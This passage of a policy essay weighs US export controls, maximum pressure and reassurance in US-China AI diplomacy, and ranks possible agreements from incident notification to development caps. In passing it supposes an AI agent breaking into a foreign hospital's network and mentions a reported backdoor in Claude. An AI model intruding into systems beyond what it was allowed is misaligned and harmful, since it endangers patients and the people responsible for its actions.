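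China would also have to believe that American restraint would last, which some Chinese analysts already doubt. With little bargaining power, China could not do much if Washington changed its policy.

### Can controls open the gap?

The case that they can is mostly about chips. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. China had reportedly imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips legally in 2024.

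The models' record supports McGuire's case less well. Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, argues that three years of escalating restrictions created no lasting gap between US and Chinese models, and that the gap narrowed. McGuire's answer, that nobody has tried controls without loopholes, is a good one. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire points out that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell China its H200, at the time the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale there. A House committee later said that Washington had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations.

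But Washington may be unable to close the loopholes. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says success would require stopping large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips. CSIS expects both to be extremely difficult, and thinks controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. Brookings has published an argument that extending chip controls to third countries, as the November rule does, would accomplish little except isolating American companies.

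Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese laboratories lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. Part of the present gap would therefore exist without any controls, and it is hard to say how far tighter controls could widen it.

McGuire's argument requires only that controls slow China enough to widen the gap to 18 to 24 months. He gives no calculation for that figure, but a simple one shows how long it would take to reach. If the gap starts at 8 months, American progress continues at its present pace, and Chinese developers advance at a fraction f of that pace, the gap after t months is 8 + (1 − f)t months.

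| Pace of Chinese progress compared with American | Time until the gap is 18 months | Time until it is 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 16 months |
| Half | 20 months | 32 months |
| Three-quarters | 40 months | 64 months |

Even if Chinese progress halved overnight, the gap would take 20 months to widen to 18 months. The actual slowdown would be more gradual, because the chips already in China would keep working. McGuire says AI models are doubling in capability every four months, and at that rate American models would double five times in those 20 months. That wait may be acceptable if the greatest dangers are more than a few years away, but if they are close, maximum pressure postpones an agreement until after the period when it would matter most.

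The pressure would also have to look permanent. HeadTopics reported that Trump, in a Fox News interview the week of the Shenzhen summit, suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. A Chinese leader who expected that would have good reason to wait.

### The case for reassurance

McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as "posing a profound risk to its national security". This would deliberately make a rival feel less safe, and under the security dilemma, the rival may respond by arming faster. In a stag hunt, even a state that would prefer mutual restraint races if it trusts its rival too little, and sanctions can only lower that trust. If China prefers mutual restraint but distrusts the United States, maximum pressure could destroy an agreement that both sides wanted, whereas if China is seeking gains,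 reassurance would give it more time and chips.

Xiao worries about a cycle of escalation that has already begun. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on security grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model at work.

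She advises governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, stop describing every AI development as part of the rivalry, and let technical experts keep meeting. She would begin with misuse by non-state actors, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons, which she considers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. A joint technical group could then meet regularly to compare how the two countries test models and report failures. She thinks AI's effects on children, jobs and education may be the least sensitive subject and a good place to show goodwill.

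The advice against imposing sanctions just before talks would restrict Washington more than it appears to. Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026, and The Straits Times reported that a fourth was expected in December. With meetings this frequent, following the advice would mean an almost permanent freeze on sanctions.

#### McGuire's reply

McGuire objects that loosening the controls stakes American security on China's goodwill. This is a strong objection to trading advanced chips for promises, because China keeps the chips if the promises fail. It is weaker against Xiao, who doesn't ask Washington in her article to remove any existing controls. McGuire's list doesn't include a freeze on new restrictions during talks, and the United States would keep its current advantages under such a freeze. He would probably make two fair points in reply, that a freeze also preserves the loopholes and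 that Xiao doesn't offer any Chinese constraint in exchange.

#### Chinese chipmaking

Pressure through export controls may also reduce American leverage, because China would no longer have to care about American export rules if it made its own chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's response to the controls as a "whole-of-nation effort" to free itself from Western chip technology. ITIF (2025), a US technology policy think tank, supports keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but argues that blocking Nvidia's weaker H20 would speed up this effort.

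McGuire doubts that Huawei can catch Nvidia, but he acknowledged in a Council on Foreign Relations interview that China has caught up in technologies where people thought it couldn't.

But loosening the controls might not slow Chinese chipmaking either. Washington began to allow H200 sales under licence, but by November 2026 Bessent was describing a "paucity" of Chinese orders, according to Mint. He attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. (The House committee's figure of nearly 900,000 is for approvals, which may not lead to orders.) Beijing has probably concluded that a supply Washington can cut off at any time is unsafe, whatever the current rules are. The argument that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is therefore weaker now than it was in 2019.

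Retaliation is a more immediate risk. The Straits Times reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, and that new controls on rare earths would wreck the trade truce.

### Why Sheehan won't trade chips for safety

Some negotiators might combine the two approaches by offering China better chips in return for safety commitments. Sheehan opposes this. He argues that AI safety is a complicated, changing problem, so only people who want to solve it will make progress, and a government that treats it as a concession will work on it half-heartedly. McGuire would also keep export controls out of the talks.

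Sheehan's argument is convincing for testing and research, where a reluctant participant can follow every instruction and still miss the danger. It applies less well to a cap on chips or data centres, because inspectors can count chips whether or not the owner cares about safety. Similarly, the superpowers traded limits on different weapons in SALT without either having to be enthusiastic.

### How safety exchanges can leak capability

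Even talks that don't involve chips could help China catch up, because some safety methods also make models more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that get better ratings. Developers can use this method to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow instructions well or promote Communist Party ideology. Developers everywhere already know the method, so discussing it would reveal little. The concern is that talks could reveal a future method with similar uses.

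RAND describes two other ways that safety work could improve AI capabilities. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could be used to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, and these would be especially valuable to developers short of chips.

Sheehan's test allows for some leakage, since a 25 percent gain in safety would outweigh a 2 percent gain in capability. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, and the same technique may be worth much more to a developer with few chips than to one with plenty. The test is still useful because negotiators have to compare the two effects before they share anything. When the two are too close, Sheehan would move the conversation from the details of a specific test to general approaches to testing.

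His test leaves out the possibility that safety measures encourage more risk-taking, which RAND compares to a driver going faster when given seatbelts and brakes. American officials withheld nuclear weapon locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would lead it to keep its weapons closer to launch. Similarly, operators of power stations or military systems may adopt a safer model when they would never have used the old one. If a technique cuts accidents per use by 25 percent, total accidents fall only if use rises by less than a third, and they rise by half if use doubles.

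RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal, particularly if AI progress speeds up. It considers non-technical subjects safer to discuss, such as risk management, thresholds for dangerous behaviour and running a safety institute. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required in some form.

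### Agreements ranked by how much they depend on motive

A government may know only that its rival might want to overtake or dominate it. For each possible agreement, it can still assess whether such a rival would comply and how much harm a violation would cause. The five agreements below are ordered from least to most dependent on the rival's motives.

1. **Incident notification.** A state whose AI agent has broken into a foreign hospital's network wants to explain itself before the other side retaliates, even if it has no goodwill at all. It could stay silent, or use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, but the other government would be no worse informed than it is now and could check the story against its own evidence. Even McGuire grants that dialogue can build confidence.

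2. **Human control of nuclear use.** Neither government benefits if a faulty machine starts a nuclear war. A secret automatic launch system would also deter nobody, because the rival wouldn't know about it. This ranks below notification because nobody can check the promise and a violation could be catastrophic. A wider rule on military AI would rank much lower, since faster decisions can win battles, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

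3. **Action against non-state misuse.** Both governments want to keep biological weapons from terrorists, and McGuire and Xiao agree on this. But the means of doing so affect the two sides unequally. Restricting open-weight models would hurt Chinese companies more, and a warning about a hacking method could help the other state's own hackers. A competitive government would support the measures that mostly burden its rival and delay the rest.

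4. **Shared testing methods.** Here the recipient's intentions matter directly, because it decides whether to use a cyber test to find a dangerous ability or to train one. The sender can't take the knowledge back. Careful selection reduces the problem, and an exchange limited to how each country organises its testing would belong higher on this list.

5. **Caps on development.** A cap asks each side to give up the thing it is competing for, and a rival that cheated successfully could gain a lasting advantage. The checks are also weakest where the temptation is greatest, and Gan's results suggest that a cheating follower could catch up faster the longer a pause lasted. A government would need either strong evidence that its rival wanted restraint or much better inspections than exist in 2026.

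Maximum pressure is mainly meant to make caps possible. The agreements near the top of the list don't require China to change its aims first, but pressure could still put them at risk. Beijing has suspended arms control talks before to protest American policy on Taiwan. It would have less reason to close an incident channel, since it might need that channel the next time one of its own systems fails.
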